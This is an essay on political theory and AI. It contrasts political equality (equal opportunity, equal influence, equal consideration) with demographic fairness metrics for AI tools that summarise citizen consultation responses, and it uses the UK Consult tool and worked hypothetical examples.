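# Political Equality as a Design Constraint on AI, and How It Differs from Demographic Fairness

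## Background: collective decisions, AI systems that handle citizen input, and fairness metrics

Political equality is the ideal that the members of a group have an equal say in its decisions. Demographic fairness requires that a system's decisions or errors not differ unjustifiably between groups defined by race, sex or another protected trait. Both ideals apply to the AI systems that governments have begun using to read, sort and condense what citizens tell them. Treating either ideal as a design constraint means that such a system must satisfy it before its builders pursue other goals, such as speed or low cost.

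A British case shows the kind of system at issue. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, asked the public for evidence through a 73-question questionnaire. It counted 50,114 responses, about 96% of which came through campaign groups, and handled them in several ways (Independent Water Commission, 2025).

| Route | Responses | Treatment |
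| --- | --- | --- |
| Online questionnaire | 1,605 | Staff counted the multiple-choice answers; an AI tool helped them find themes in the written ones |
| Email and post | 164 | As above for answers in questionnaire format; policy experts read long submissions individually |
| Survey by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage | 28,458 | Staff merged answers with the main analysis where the questions matched, and otherwise analysed them separately |
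| Survey by Organise | 15,741 | Same as for the 38 Degrees survey |
| Second survey by Surfers Against Sewage | 3,176 | Staff did not analyse all the answers themselves, but reviewed the campaign's own summary |
| WildFish template emails | 970 | Staff summarised them together |

According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, its own AI tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. The figure of 50,000 is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account, in which several thousand responses never went through the main analysis. The 22 hours average out to under two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have checked every response.

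Consult's accuracy looks respectable. It had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of human reviewers, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrongly assigned themes and missed ones. Consult also matched at least one of the two groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. This second comparison is a worse guide because it favors Consult, since matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one.

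None of this settles whether each of the 50,114 people counted equally, and it isn't obvious what would. A water company that sent a long submission had an expert's full attention, while a member of the public who filled in the questionnaire was counted in the percentage beside a theme. Of the 361 people who explained why they had picked "other" as their top priority, 19% mentioned nationalisation, making it the most common of the five themes that the Commission published. A point made by only one person had no chance of reaching that list. The 970 people who sent the WildFish email share one short summary, and it's unclear whether that gives them too little weight or is a fair way to treat copies of the same message.

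In *Fairness, Equality, and Democracy* (2006), the political scientist Sidney Verba treats equal voice as the test of a fair democratic process, and separates it from whether officials then hear all messages equally and respond to them equally. Verba also points out that political activity sends officials both information and pressure. A second copy of a template email adds pressure but almost no information. Software that merges duplicates therefore keeps the information and loses the pressure, unless it also reports how many copies arrived. The Commission did report the number, and took it as a sign of public support.

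In a single process such as this one, equal voice means that each participant's contribution can shape the result as much as anyone else's. Theorists disagree about whether political equality in general means equal opportunity, equal influence or equal consideration.

### Four roles for AI

People have used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, for more than sorting comments. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) reviewed research projects that apply LLMs to democratic decisions and found four roles: summarising, aggregating, representing and facilitating. They are sceptical of several of these uses.

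Consult summarises consultation responses, and governments have taken this use of AI furthest. Britain's Department for Transport runs around 55 consultations a year and developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that one exercise can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses and that the tool cuts the work from months to hours. Consult is still being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. In an earlier evaluation on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes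 much more extensive human checking in a government consultation on AI regulation, where software helped with the summary but staff still read every response.

Aggregating means combining opinions into a result, for instance by finding the statements that most people support. In 2024 the Finnish innovation fund Sitra ran a national consultation on Polis, a platform where participants agree or disagree with short statements and add their own. More than 18,000 people took part, and the software mapped how their opinions clustered. LLMs can also write new statements. In "Generative Social Choice", a project that Lazar and Manuali discuss at length, researchers gathered participants' opinions and had GPT-4 draft statements that it predicted people would support, including some that nobody had proposed. On abortion policy, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their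 view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

An AI delegate is an LLM that represents a person in a collective decision by predicting their views and acting on them. One research team trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could stand in for those people. This role remains mostly a proposal. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* treats agents that voice a citizen's chosen opinions as a future possibility and describes the current use of AI agents in participation as very limited.

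Facilitating means guiding a discussion. At a three-day community dialogue in Derry/Londonderry in April 2025, facilitators used a tool called Echo to transcribe conversations live and identify topics and opinions. Software can also do some of the facilitating itself. When the Chilean Senate brought 514 citizens together online in 2021 to discuss pensions and healthcare, an automated facilitator called Alice allocated speaking time and prompted quiet participants to speak.

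### How widely governments use these tools

The best available overview is a 2026 study by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. It collected 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted them by task. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) reports that the most common task is sense-making, the analysis and summary of large amounts of text, with 15 cases. Nine cases involve chatbots that help people find their way through a process, eight involve translation and four involve facilitation. Transcription, moderation, the simulation of policy options and platforms for structured dialogue, such as Polis, have three cases each. The remaining two cases involve tools that help produce information.

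These categories only partly match Lazar and Manuali's. Sense-making is roughly summarising, and the dialogue platforms do much of the aggregating, but no category corresponds to AI delegates. Translation, transcription and chatbots, which together account for 20 cases, mainly help people to take part at all. This matters for equality at an earlier stage, because someone who cannot read the questionnaire cannot submit views that a summary might then omit.

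The counts are weak evidence of how common each use is worldwide, because the researchers found their cases through desk research and warn that the findings do not generalise. The study does show that the practice has spread well beyond a few laboratories, though unevenly. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* describes adoption as mostly ad hoc or in pilots, with local governments in the lead. In a typical case, the city of Cambridge's consultation team used a sense-making tool to analyse residents' comments about a design code for the city's northern neighbourhoods, and estimated that the tool had halved the time needed.

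### Three fairness metrics

Researchers usually use statistical tests to judge whether an AI system is fair. These tests became prominent in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news site ProPublica reported that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet a given score predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that the two sides of the dispute were relying on different measures of fairness.

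The same measures can apply to comments. Suppose a department uses a model to pick out comments that contain new evidence, so that an official will read those in full. Two ethnic groups, A and B, send 100 comments each. The model gives each comment a score of 0.8 or 0.2, its estimate of the probability that the comment contains new evidence, and flags those that score 0.8. Officials later read all 200 comments and record which ones contained new evidence.

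| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments | 100 | 100 |
| Comments with new evidence | 50 | 32 |
| Scored 0.8, so flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, with new evidence | 40 | 16 |
| Scored 0.2, so not flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged, with new evidence | 10 | 16 |

F = 1 means that a comment is flagged, and E = 1 means that it contains new evidence. S is the score, G is the group, and P(x | y) is the probability of x given y.

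Demographic parity compares how often the system selects people from each group:

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

The model flags 50% of group A's comments and 20% of group B's, so it fails the test. An auditor can run it using only the flags and each commenter's group, without knowing which comments deserved a flag.

Equalized odds compares error rates. Among comments that do contain new evidence, the model should flag the same share in each group, and likewise among comments that don't:

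P(F = 1 | E = e, G = A) = P(F = 1 | E = e, G = B), for e = 1 and e = 0

The model flags 40 of group A's 50 valuable comments (80%) but only 16 of group B's 32 (50%). It also wrongly flags 10 of group A's other 50 comments (20%) and 4 of group B's other 68 (about 6%). Both rates differ between the groups, so the model fails both requirements. The auditor now needs to know whether each comment in the sample is valuable, including the unflagged ones.

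Calibration within groups asks whether a score means the same thing whoever receives it:

P(E = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and both groups g

Of the comments that scored 0.8, 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 20 in group B contain new evidence, which is 80% in each group. Of those that scored 0.2, 10 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 80 in group B do, which is 20% in each group, so the model passes. This test requires the scores, the right answers, the groups, and enough comments at each score to estimate the shares.

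The same model is therefore fair by one measure and unfair by two others, and adjusting it doesn't remove the conflict. The department could reach demographic parity by flagging 30 more of group B's comments, but these would have to be comments that scored 0.2, and only about six of them would contain new evidence. A flag would then be right 80% of the time for group A and 44% of the time for group B.

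A little algebra shows why. Let p be the share of a group's comments that contain new evidence, t the share of those that the model flags, and v the share of flags that are right. The share f of the remaining comments that the model wrongly flags is then

f = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a model finds the same share of true cases in two groups (t), and the same share of its flags are correct in each (v). If true cases are more common in one group than in the other (p), the groups' false positive rates (f) must differ, unless the model makes no false flags or finds no true cases. In 2016 Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved results of this kind. They showed that a score cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds except in unusual cases, such as perfect prediction or equal underlying rates. Philosophers still disagree about which of the measures, if any,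 captures what fairness requires.

Limited data also make it hard to apply fairness metrics to consultations. The water commission's published breakdown of its respondents covers the capacity in which they replied and where they live or operate, which is not enough to compare ethnic groups or the sexes. It is also hard to establish the right answers when practised reviewers agree with each other only 55% of the time. Some developers still look for demographic bias. Computer Weekly reported that the team behind the Department for Transport's tool did so, although the tool does not explicitly use demographic variables.

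### Social choice and deliberative democracy

Social choice theory studies how a group should turn its members' preferences over a list of options into one result. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule. Theorists state conditions that a good rule should meet, then work out which rules, if any, meet them. One such condition is anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two people swap their views. Even a rule as simple as majority rule can fail to produce a winner. Suppose one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how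 people rank those two, and avoiding a dictator. Lazar and Manuali compare an LLM that condenses opinions to an aggregation rule that takes texts as inputs, except that the LLM can also add options to the list.

Deliberative democracy emphasises the discussion that comes before a vote. On this view, a decision is legitimate when it follows from reasons that people have exchanged as equals, and participants should be ready to change their minds. Theorists in this tradition therefore ask who gets to speak and whether a contribution gets uptake, meaning that others consider it and respond. Citizens' assemblies try to put the idea into practice. For a 2024 assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, organisers wrote to 12,500 residents and chose 30 of them to reflect the county's population. Over two weekends, the members heard evidence, discussed it and produced 23 recommendations.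 The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Verba quotes, held that in a fair process the strength of an argument does not depend on the social identity of the person who makes it. Barry wanted such a process to aim at consensus and, where that proved impossible, to treat everybody equally, for instance by giving each person one vote.

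## What political equality requires: equal opportunity, equal influence or equal consideration

Barry proposed giving each person one vote when discussion fails to produce consensus. This rule fixes how much each ballot counts, but it does not settle whether anything is wrong when many people never vote or when one broadcaster changes thousands of votes. Theorists disagree about these cases because some want to equalise people's opportunity for influence, others their actual influence, and others the consideration their views receive.

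### Impact and influence

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), distinguished two ways to measure political power. A person's impact is the difference they can make alone, by voting for or choosing one option over another. Their influence also includes the difference they can make by leading others to believe, vote or choose the same way. A newspaper's owner and one of its readers have the same impact in an election because each has one vote, but the owner has much more influence. Later writers often use "influence" for both, calling a vote formal influence and persuasion informal influence.

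Equal impact is too weak a standard for a democracy. It requires one vote each and electoral districts of equal size, but a government could censor one side of a debate without changing anybody's impact. Dworkin also rejects equal influence as the standard. People who resent a Rockefeller's political influence might object to unequal influence as such, or they might object to the unjust fortune and see the influence as one of its worst effects. To separate the two objections, Dworkin imagines a society that distributes wealth fairly but where some people still have more influence because they studied harder, spent more of their equal share on campaigning, or earned trust by how they lived. He sees no reason to object to their greater influence. Campaigning would be "only a pointless minuet of deference" if people held back their arguments to keep influence equal, because they would no longer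 be trying to get the right answer.

Dworkin also compares citizens with officials. A dictatorship can make its subjects perfectly equal to one another by giving them no power at all, so democracy must require more than equality among citizens. *Having Enough of a Say* similarly points out that giving nobody a vote is as equal as giving everybody one, and argues from this that people are owed enough say rather than an equal say. Citizens and officials could in principle have equal influence. If senators always voted as most of their constituents wished, a senator's own opinion would count for no more than any constituent's. Dworkin doubts that people would want this on questions of right and wrong, where they expect officials to lead.

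### Equal opportunity for influence

Most philosophers who value political equality define it as equal opportunity for influence. On this view, two people are political equals if they are equally able to affect a decision, whether or not they use that ability. Wodak, who attacks the view in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* (*Philosophical Review*, 2024), counts Robert Dahl, Thomas Christiano, Harry Brighouse, Niko Kolodny and John Rawls among its many supporters. Critics of political equality define it the same way. Estlund, in *Political Quality*, describes it as "equal availability of power or influence" and rejects it because unequal input may increase input overall.

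The view rests on two arguments. Wodak calls one of them the argument from power, and Viehoff (2019), in *Power and Equality*, gives a compact version:

1. Political equality is a matter of how a group distributes political power among its members.
2. Political power consists in the opportunity to influence the group's political decisions, such as its laws.
3. So people have equal political power when they have equal opportunity to influence those decisions.

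A citizen who stays at home on election day has as much power as a neighbour who votes, because power is an ability and people keep abilities they don't use. Viehoff adds that someone who has to register in March to vote in May, and doesn't, has no power over the May result, because they had only an opportunity to acquire the opportunity to vote. This definition of power doesn't settle whether that person has grounds for complaint.

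The argument from apathy comes from Brighouse, who in 1996 described two citizens, Julian and Sandy. Julian has "boundless enthusiasm" for public life, while Sandy would rather "hone his psychic talents". Julian ends up with more influence, and Brighouse asks why that should matter. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Julian and Sandy have the same opportunity to influence decisions.
2. Julian has more influence only because Sandy is less interested and chooses not to take part.
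3. An inequality that results from a person's own lack of interest does that person no wrong.
4. So unequal influence is not in itself a failure of political equality.

This argument is easier to accept for Sandy than for a whole social class. It treats a lack of interest as a free choice, which is less plausible when people have stopped caring because nobody has listened to them.

Brighouse also proposed measuring available influence as the probability that a person would get their way if everyone took part and nobody knew what anyone else wanted. An analyst can work this out from the rules and circumstances of a decision before anyone takes part. Supporters of equal opportunity care about more than legal rights. Bagg notes in a *Review of Democratic Equality* that Christiano, Kolodny and Viehoff also care about resources such as money, information and time.

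### The right to vote without the duty

Wodak defends the opposing view, that political equality is equality of influence itself. Most earlier writers mentioned this view only to dismiss it. Wodak came to it through an episode in Australian electoral law.

Australia requires its citizens to enrol as voters and then to vote. In 1962 the Commonwealth Electoral Act gave all Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults the vote in federal elections. The interior minister, Gordon Freeth, said it would show the world that Aboriginal people enjoyed "complete political equality". But subsection 42(5) exempted Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders from compulsory enrolment, so they had the right to vote without the duty that everyone else had until Parliament repealed the exemption in 1983.

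The official reason for the exemption was that nomadic people were hard to enrol. Critics pointed out at the time that the same difficulties affected all voting in the outback, and that many First Nations citizens weren't nomadic. Wodak relies on John Chesterman and Brian Galligan, who concluded that legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment but feared a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to decide an election. The exemption let First Nations citizens vote but made it likely that most wouldn't. Overall turnout was about 95% at every federal election in the period. Accurate figures for First Nations citizens are hard to find, but several researchers say the exemption significantly lowered their participation.

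Wodak argues that the exemption made First Nations citizens less politically equal by reducing their actual influence on elections. It didn't reduce their opportunity, because they were as free and as able to vote as anyone else. If this is right, political equality can't be the same as equal opportunity.

### Replies on behalf of equal opportunity

A defender of equal opportunity could say that the exemption was racist but not politically unequal. Wodak answers that if the state had picked the exempted people at random, they would still have had a complaint about political equality.

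Another possible reply is that the exemption did reduce First Nations citizens' opportunity. Wodak tests this by comparing each group's options. First Nations citizens could vote or abstain, while other citizens could only vote. If opportunity is measured by options, First Nations citizens had more of it, and the non-Indigenous majority had grounds for complaint. Even if other citizens are treated as able to abstain by paying a fine, which Wodak puts at $20, First Nations citizens still had better options because they could abstain for free.

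Wodak rejects redescribing the fine for not voting as a payment for voting that First Nations citizens missed out on. Wodak points out that Australian rules have sometimes fined only First Nations citizens for drinking alcohol, and nobody would say that those rules gave them a bonus for staying sober.

The political theorist Lisa Hill has suggested a subtler difference in burden, since a state that makes people vote also has to make voting easy. But states often impose duties without making them easy to perform, as the US does with tax returns, and the repeal in 1983 didn't bring First Nations voters the help that Hill describes. Wodak also imagines a system in which voting is optional for everyone, but the state enrols non-Indigenous citizens automatically and leaves First Nations citizens to enrol by ticking a box. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, but the default would still lower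 First Nations turnout, and Wodak thinks it would still make those citizens less politically equal.

It might seem obvious that people whom the state has made less likely to vote have less voting power. But voting power measures how likely a ballot is to change the result if the person casts it:

P(changes the result) = P(votes) × P(changes the result | votes)

Suppose that any extra ballot has a 0.01% chance of deciding a seat. Every citizen in the district then has the same voting power, but a citizen who is 95% likely to vote has a 0.0095% chance of deciding the seat, and one who is 50% likely to vote has a 0.005% chance. The exemption lowered First Nations citizens' probability of voting, but not their voting power. Their power as a group was also unchanged on standard measures, which assume that everyone votes. A defender of the argument from power can't count likely abstention as a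 loss of power, because the argument depends on the distinction between having an ability and using it.

The most promising reply changes the definition of opportunity. Wodak applies to elections a principle of fair opportunity that many readers attribute to Rawls. On this principle, citizens who are equally motivated to vote should be equally likely to vote. Wodak illustrates it with two teenagers who are equally able to find a job and care equally little about getting one. One will lose an allowance if he doesn't find work, so he is more likely to apply. The Australian rules violated fair opportunity in the same way, because they made equally motivated citizens vote at different rates. The case of Julian and Sandy is still not a problem, because their motivations differ.

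Wodak makes four objections to this version. To apply it, a state would have to find out why some groups vote less than others. Married people vote more than single people partly because spouses bring each other to the polls, so the state would have to encourage single people to vote. Older people vote more than younger people partly because they care more about politics, so to that extent the state should leave the gap alone. Official judgments that some groups don't care could be demeaning. They would also be unreliable, since many surveys show men voting more than women, while recent studies of validated turnout show the opposite. And a governing party would be tempted to decide that its opponents' supporters were apathetic.

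These three objections mainly concern whether a government could apply the principle, and a supporter could answer that a principle may be correct even if governments would apply it badly. Wodak's other objection is harder to answer. Rawls worried that poverty keeps people from using their political rights. According to research Wodak cites, the decision to vote depends much more on motivation than on the burdens of voting, and poor people tend to be less motivated. If poverty keeps people from voting by making them feel that politics isn't for them, a principle that permits differences in motivation will permit much of what worried Rawls.

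### What equal influence asks of the state

Wodak argues that citizens are joint authors of the law, and that the state should treat them as equals in that role. Two people who are equally free to write a book are equal coauthors only if both contribute. The state therefore has a duty of equal respect, which forbids it from trying to make some citizens more likely to take part than others, and a duty of equal responsiveness, which requires it to seek contributions from people who are silent. Wodak compares the state to a research assistant who works for two coauthors, one of whom has lost interest. To treat them as equals, the assistant has to ask that coauthor for input instead of just following the other's instructions.

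Wodak concludes that voting should be compulsory for everyone. *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic* (2025), an objection published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes an imaginary society where almost everyone turns out but most people cast blank or random ballots. The minority who vote for reasons would then have disproportionate influence, so compulsion could fail by Wodak's own standard. The objection matters only if many real voters would behave this way when compelled to vote.

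Equal influence looks much less plausible for persuasion. The journalist Ezra Klein has more influence than an equally passionate pundit who speaks badly and has no audience, and it would be absurd to make Klein talk less. Wodak avoids this result by treating equal influence as a regulative principle, which governs what citizens can demand of the state, not whether the distribution of influence in a society is good or bad overall. The unsuccessful pundit can't demand that the state silence Klein or force people to listen to the pundit instead, because neither is the state's role. Citizens can demand that the state enforce a duty to vote, and perhaps that it regulate political donations and discourage people from paying more attention to celebrities than to ordinary people. Private citizens, however, are free to mobilise only the voters they agree with.

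These limits make the view easier to accept and bring it closer to its rival, equal opportunity, whose supporters also want to regulate political donations. The main practical disagreement is about people who could take part but don't. Wodak doesn't claim to have proved the view, and says its hardest problem is representative government, since representatives have far more influence than other citizens. Representative government poses the same problem for equal opportunity.

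### Equal consideration and equal standing

Other theorists think neither opportunity nor influence is the right thing to measure. In *Political Equality* (1989), Charles Beitz called equal opportunity for influence "the simple view", described it as an orthodoxy, and rejected it. His alternative is contractualist, meaning it judges political arrangements by whether they can be justified to each citizen. According to Wodak, it does not require equal influence or equal participation.

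James Lindley Wilson's *Democratic Equality* (2019) replaces equal opportunity and equal influence with "appropriate consideration". As Bagg explains the argument, counting votes treats other people's opinions as forces that a majority can outweigh. But opinions are also judgments, and respecting people's autonomy means engaging with what they think before making up one's own mind. Wilson's model is friendship. If one friend in a group loves classical music and the others don't, the others can show consideration without giving that friend a fixed share of the decisions. They can go to a concert now and then, seriously discuss the idea of going, or let that friend settle the details of some other plan.

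Unlike equal influence, this account can distinguish a speaker who wins people over through talent and hard work from one who wins because the audience is prejudiced against the other speaker. The gap in influence could be the same in both cases, but only in the second have the listeners failed to consider someone's views properly. Wilson calls the broader problem "deliberative neglect" and defends limits on campaign spending as a way to reduce it.

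Bagg objects that nobody can observe consideration. A politician who thought hard about a letter and rejected it may act just like one who threw it away. Bagg takes from Christiano the idea that political equality has to be publicly visible, so that people on the losing side can see that they had the same vote as everyone else. Being told that the winners had considered their views would be a poor substitute. The objection is a serious problem for any theory that judges a political system by what people think, but it doesn't rule out indirect evidence. *Political equality* (Beramendi, Besley and Levi, 2024) also defines the ideal as equal consideration, and studies it through patterns of participation and representation. It finds that politics is still concentrated among educated people, even in advanced democracies.

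Kolodny and Viehoff both approach political equality through social standing, though they define equal power as equal opportunity. Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) starts from the claim that people may object to being placed below others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Officials have more power than everyone else, but according to Wilson's (2024) review, Kolodny thinks citizens avoid being subordinate to officials if they jointly control them and have equal opportunity for formal and informal influence.

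Viehoff doubts that equal standing leads so easily to equal power. The argument that it does has three premises: some egalitarian relationships are valuable in themselves, roughly equal power is an essential part of them, and a political community should have relationships of that kind. Its supporters tend to draw on two examples, a society without castes and a friendship between equals, but neither supports all three premises. The ideal of a casteless society clearly applies to a whole country, but it rules out only certain ways of justifying unequal power. Friends do need roughly equal power over what they do together, but it's doubtful that millions of strangers should relate to one another as friends.

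Viehoff also separates two ways of valuing equality. On the first, equality is only a baseline, so a good reason for giving some people more power removes the reason for equality altogether. On the second, equality is an ideal in its own right, so the same reason can outweigh it, but the loss of equality is still regrettable. Neither view makes equality a design constraint, in the sense of a condition that a system must satisfy before its builders pursue anything else. That would require a further argument that equality takes priority over other goals, and Wodak treats such priority as an optional addition to political egalitarianism.

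### A consultation that one resident in ten answers

Suppose a town invites all 10,000 of its adult residents to comment on a plan to close the main street to cars. The council will use software to count the opinions and summarise the reasons. One resident in ten writes in.

| | Homeowners | Renters | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrote in | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
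| For the closure | 200 | 160 | 360 |
| Against the closure | 600 | 40 | 640 |

The software would report that 64% of respondents oppose the closure. If the residents in each group who did not write in share the views of those who did, the town supports it by 5,250 to 4,750. That is a strong assumption, since people who write to a council may have unusually strong opinions. The uneven response does fit the finding by Beramendi and colleagues that political participation is skewed.

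Equal voice concerns only the 1,000 people who took part. The accounts of political equality differ about what the designer owes the other 9,000.

Under equal opportunity, the designer has to make sure that all 10,000 residents could have responded with similar ease and that their responses would have counted equally. Brighouse's measure suggests testing the system as if everyone had replied, without assuming anything about their views. A tool that can process only 5,000 comments would fail, even though only 1,000 arrived. So would a tool that interprets typed comments more accurately than transcribed phone calls, if some residents can only phone. The council would also need to notify every household and offer the form in the languages residents read. If it does all this, the 64% figure can stand, and the residents who did not respond are in Sandy's position.

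The council can't easily tell whether it has done enough. The response rate was 16% among homeowners and 4% among renters. Renters may never have received the letter, may work long hours, or may not care about the street. Only a lack of interest would excuse the gap, and the council can't tell from the responses which explanation is right. It could survey people who didn't reply, but many of them would probably ignore the survey too. To judge whether opportunity was fair, the council would also have to compare how motivated renters and homeowners were.

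If political equality requires equal influence, the silence of so many residents is a problem even if everyone had the same opportunity to respond. A designer might try to fix it by weighting the responses so that each renter who wrote in stands for 25 residents and each homeowner for 6.25, which would change the reported result to 52.5% in favour. This may improve an estimate of public opinion, but it doesn't give the silent residents any influence. Influence, in Wodak's sense, is the degree to which a decision depends on a person's own choices, and the decision still wouldn't depend on anything the 4,800 silent renters chose. Weighting would instead give each of the 200 renters who wrote in four times the impact of each homeowner who did.

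A designer who accepts Wodak's view would do better to seek more responses. The council could send everyone a ballot with a single question, which takes much less effort than a written comment, and then remind everyone who hasn't returned it. If the same people stayed silent at first, the reminder would go to 4,800 renters and 4,200 homeowners, so it would reach more renters than homeowners without the council singling renters out. Wodak argues for a duty to vote, which doesn't imply a duty to write comments.

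Dworkin's distinction between impact and influence matters if a drivers' club wrote the text that 300 of the homeowners sent. The club has a lot of influence, but each sender still has the impact of one response. Software that counted the 300 copies as one comment would reduce the club's influence by nearly wiping out the impact of 300 residents. Following Dworkin's reasoning, the council should instead ask where the club's influence comes from, because influence from an unjust fortune is objectionable in a way that influence from a good argument isn't.

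Under equal consideration, the designer would focus less on the percentages than on what happens to the reasons residents give. Suppose one renter points out that the closure would cut off the only step-free route to a clinic. That is 0.1% of the responses, and a summary that lists only the most common themes, like those Britain's water commission published, would leave it out. The system would need to keep every distinct reason and pass it to an official who could act on it. The official should then explain publicly why the council accepted or rejected it. Councillors also owe consideration to constituents who didn't write, so the council should look for renters' views elsewhere, such as by talking to tenants' groups. Bagg's objection is stronger here, because software can write a courteous reply to all 1,000 residents without any official having read their comments. A record of which reasons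 changed the plan would be better evidence of consideration than those replies.

Kolodny's view may allow the council to ignore the 64%. Wilson reports that Kolodny does not require citizens to control officials between elections, partly because there is then no procedure to define a fair response to what citizens want. Wilson suspects that this problem is sometimes easier to solve. A consultation with a published rule for counting responses might be such a procedure, so a council that announced a rule and then ignored the result would find it harder to rely on Kolodny's argument.

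## Why equal influence and demographic fairness are different tests

A system can pass a test for equal political influence and fail one for demographic fairness, or the reverse, though both tests sometimes detect the same problem. In the town consultation on closing the main street, renters responded a quarter as often as homeowners. If more renters than homeowners belonged to an ethnic minority, an auditor looking for demographic bias would notice the gap too. But a process can give people unequal influence without putting anybody at a disadvantage because of race, sex or another protected trait, so a developer who already audits for bias still has to check for political equality separately.

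### A lottery for the vote

Wodak made the central argument in reply to the suggestion that Australia's racial exemption from compulsory voting was discriminatory but not undemocratic. Applied to the vote itself, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If unequal influence is wrong only when it discriminates on the basis of a protected trait, then unequal influence that has nothing to do with such a trait wrongs nobody.
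2. A state could draw lots and take the vote away from half its citizens. The losers would have less influence than the winners, for reasons that have nothing to do with any protected trait.
3. The state would wrong the losers.
4. So unequal influence can be wrong without discriminating on the basis of a protected trait.

Wodak's main example is a random exemption from the duty to vote. Supporters of equal opportunity may deny that it wrongs anyone, since the exempted citizens could still vote. Taking away the vote is a better example because it removes opportunity as well as influence, so people on both sides of that dispute can accept the third premise. Wodak mentions this version in a footnote and cites David Estlund's discussion of it in a 2008 book.

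Someone might reject the third premise because every citizen had the same chance of keeping the vote. An equal chance may be enough when a citizens' assembly has only 30 places, but votes aren't scarce. The state could let everybody vote, so the lottery is only a fair way to share a shortage that the state created.

Wodak also argues that people often need facts about influence to explain why something is discrimination. Treating two groups differently doesn't always discriminate against one of them. The Indigenous Voice to Parliament, which Australians rejected in a referendum, would have treated First Nations citizens differently from others without discriminating against them. Denying them the vote did discriminate against them, and the obvious explanation is that it left them with less influence than other citizens. If the loss of influence helps to explain why the rule was discriminatory,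 then losing influence and being discriminated against can't be the same thing. Wodak concludes that denying First Nations citizens the vote wronged them in two ways, by treating them worse because of their race and by making them less than political equals.

### A thousand residents and one bypass

Suppose a town of 1,000 residents must choose between a northern and a southern route for a bypass. Each resident belongs to one of two ethnic groups, A or B, and sends the council a comment saying which route they want.

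| | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Want the north route | 490 (70%) | 60 (20%) | 550 |
| Want the south route | 210 (30%) | 240 (80%) | 450 |

The council's software counts only long comments, but nobody told the residents this. Half of each group happened to write a long one, so the software counts 350 people from group A and 150 from group B, and ignores the other 500. It still passes demographic parity because it includes 50% of each group. If every comment deserves to count, it also passes equalized odds, because it includes half of the deserving comments from each group and there are no undeserving ones to include by mistake.

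Their absence can change the result:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long comments for the north route | 220 | 20 | 240 |
| Long comments for the south route | 130 | 130 | 260 |
| Short comments for the north route | 270 | 40 | 310 |
| Short comments for the south route | 80 | 110 | 190 |

The software would report that the south route won 260 to 240, although the north route has 100 more supporters in the town. An auditor who compared only the two groups' inclusion rates would find nothing wrong.

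Now suppose the council counts every resident's preference once. The north route wins 550 to 450. If any member of group A swapped views with any member of group B, the totals would stay the same, so everyone has equal influence. But 70% of group A get the route they wanted, compared with 20% of group B. If the benefit is getting the route one wanted, the decision fails demographic parity by 50 percentage points.

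The council can't close this gap by choosing the other route, because then 30% of group A and 80% of group B would get their way. It could leave the choice to chance. If it picks the north route with probability q, the average chance of getting one's way is

Group A: 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Group B: 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

These are equal only when q = 0.5. A coin toss would give both groups the same chance, but only because the residents' views would no longer matter.

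Group B's defeat doesn't show that the vote was unfair, since one side had to lose. If the group lost on every issue for years, it might have a stronger complaint, which theorists call the problem of persistent minorities. Group B could also object to the decision itself. If the north route sends most of the traffic past group B's homes, the town may be distributing noise and fumes unfairly, even though every vote counted once.

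### What each ideal compares

The bypass example brings out four differences between the ideals.

| | Equal influence | Demographic fairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Each participant | Groups defined by protected traits |
| Good distributed | A share in one common decision | Separate benefits and burdens, such as loans or bail |
| Need for a correct answer | None for the decision itself | Needed for equalized odds and calibration, but not for demographic parity |
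| Typical remedy | Give each person's input the same weight | Change the data, the model or the cut-off score, sometimes differently for each group |

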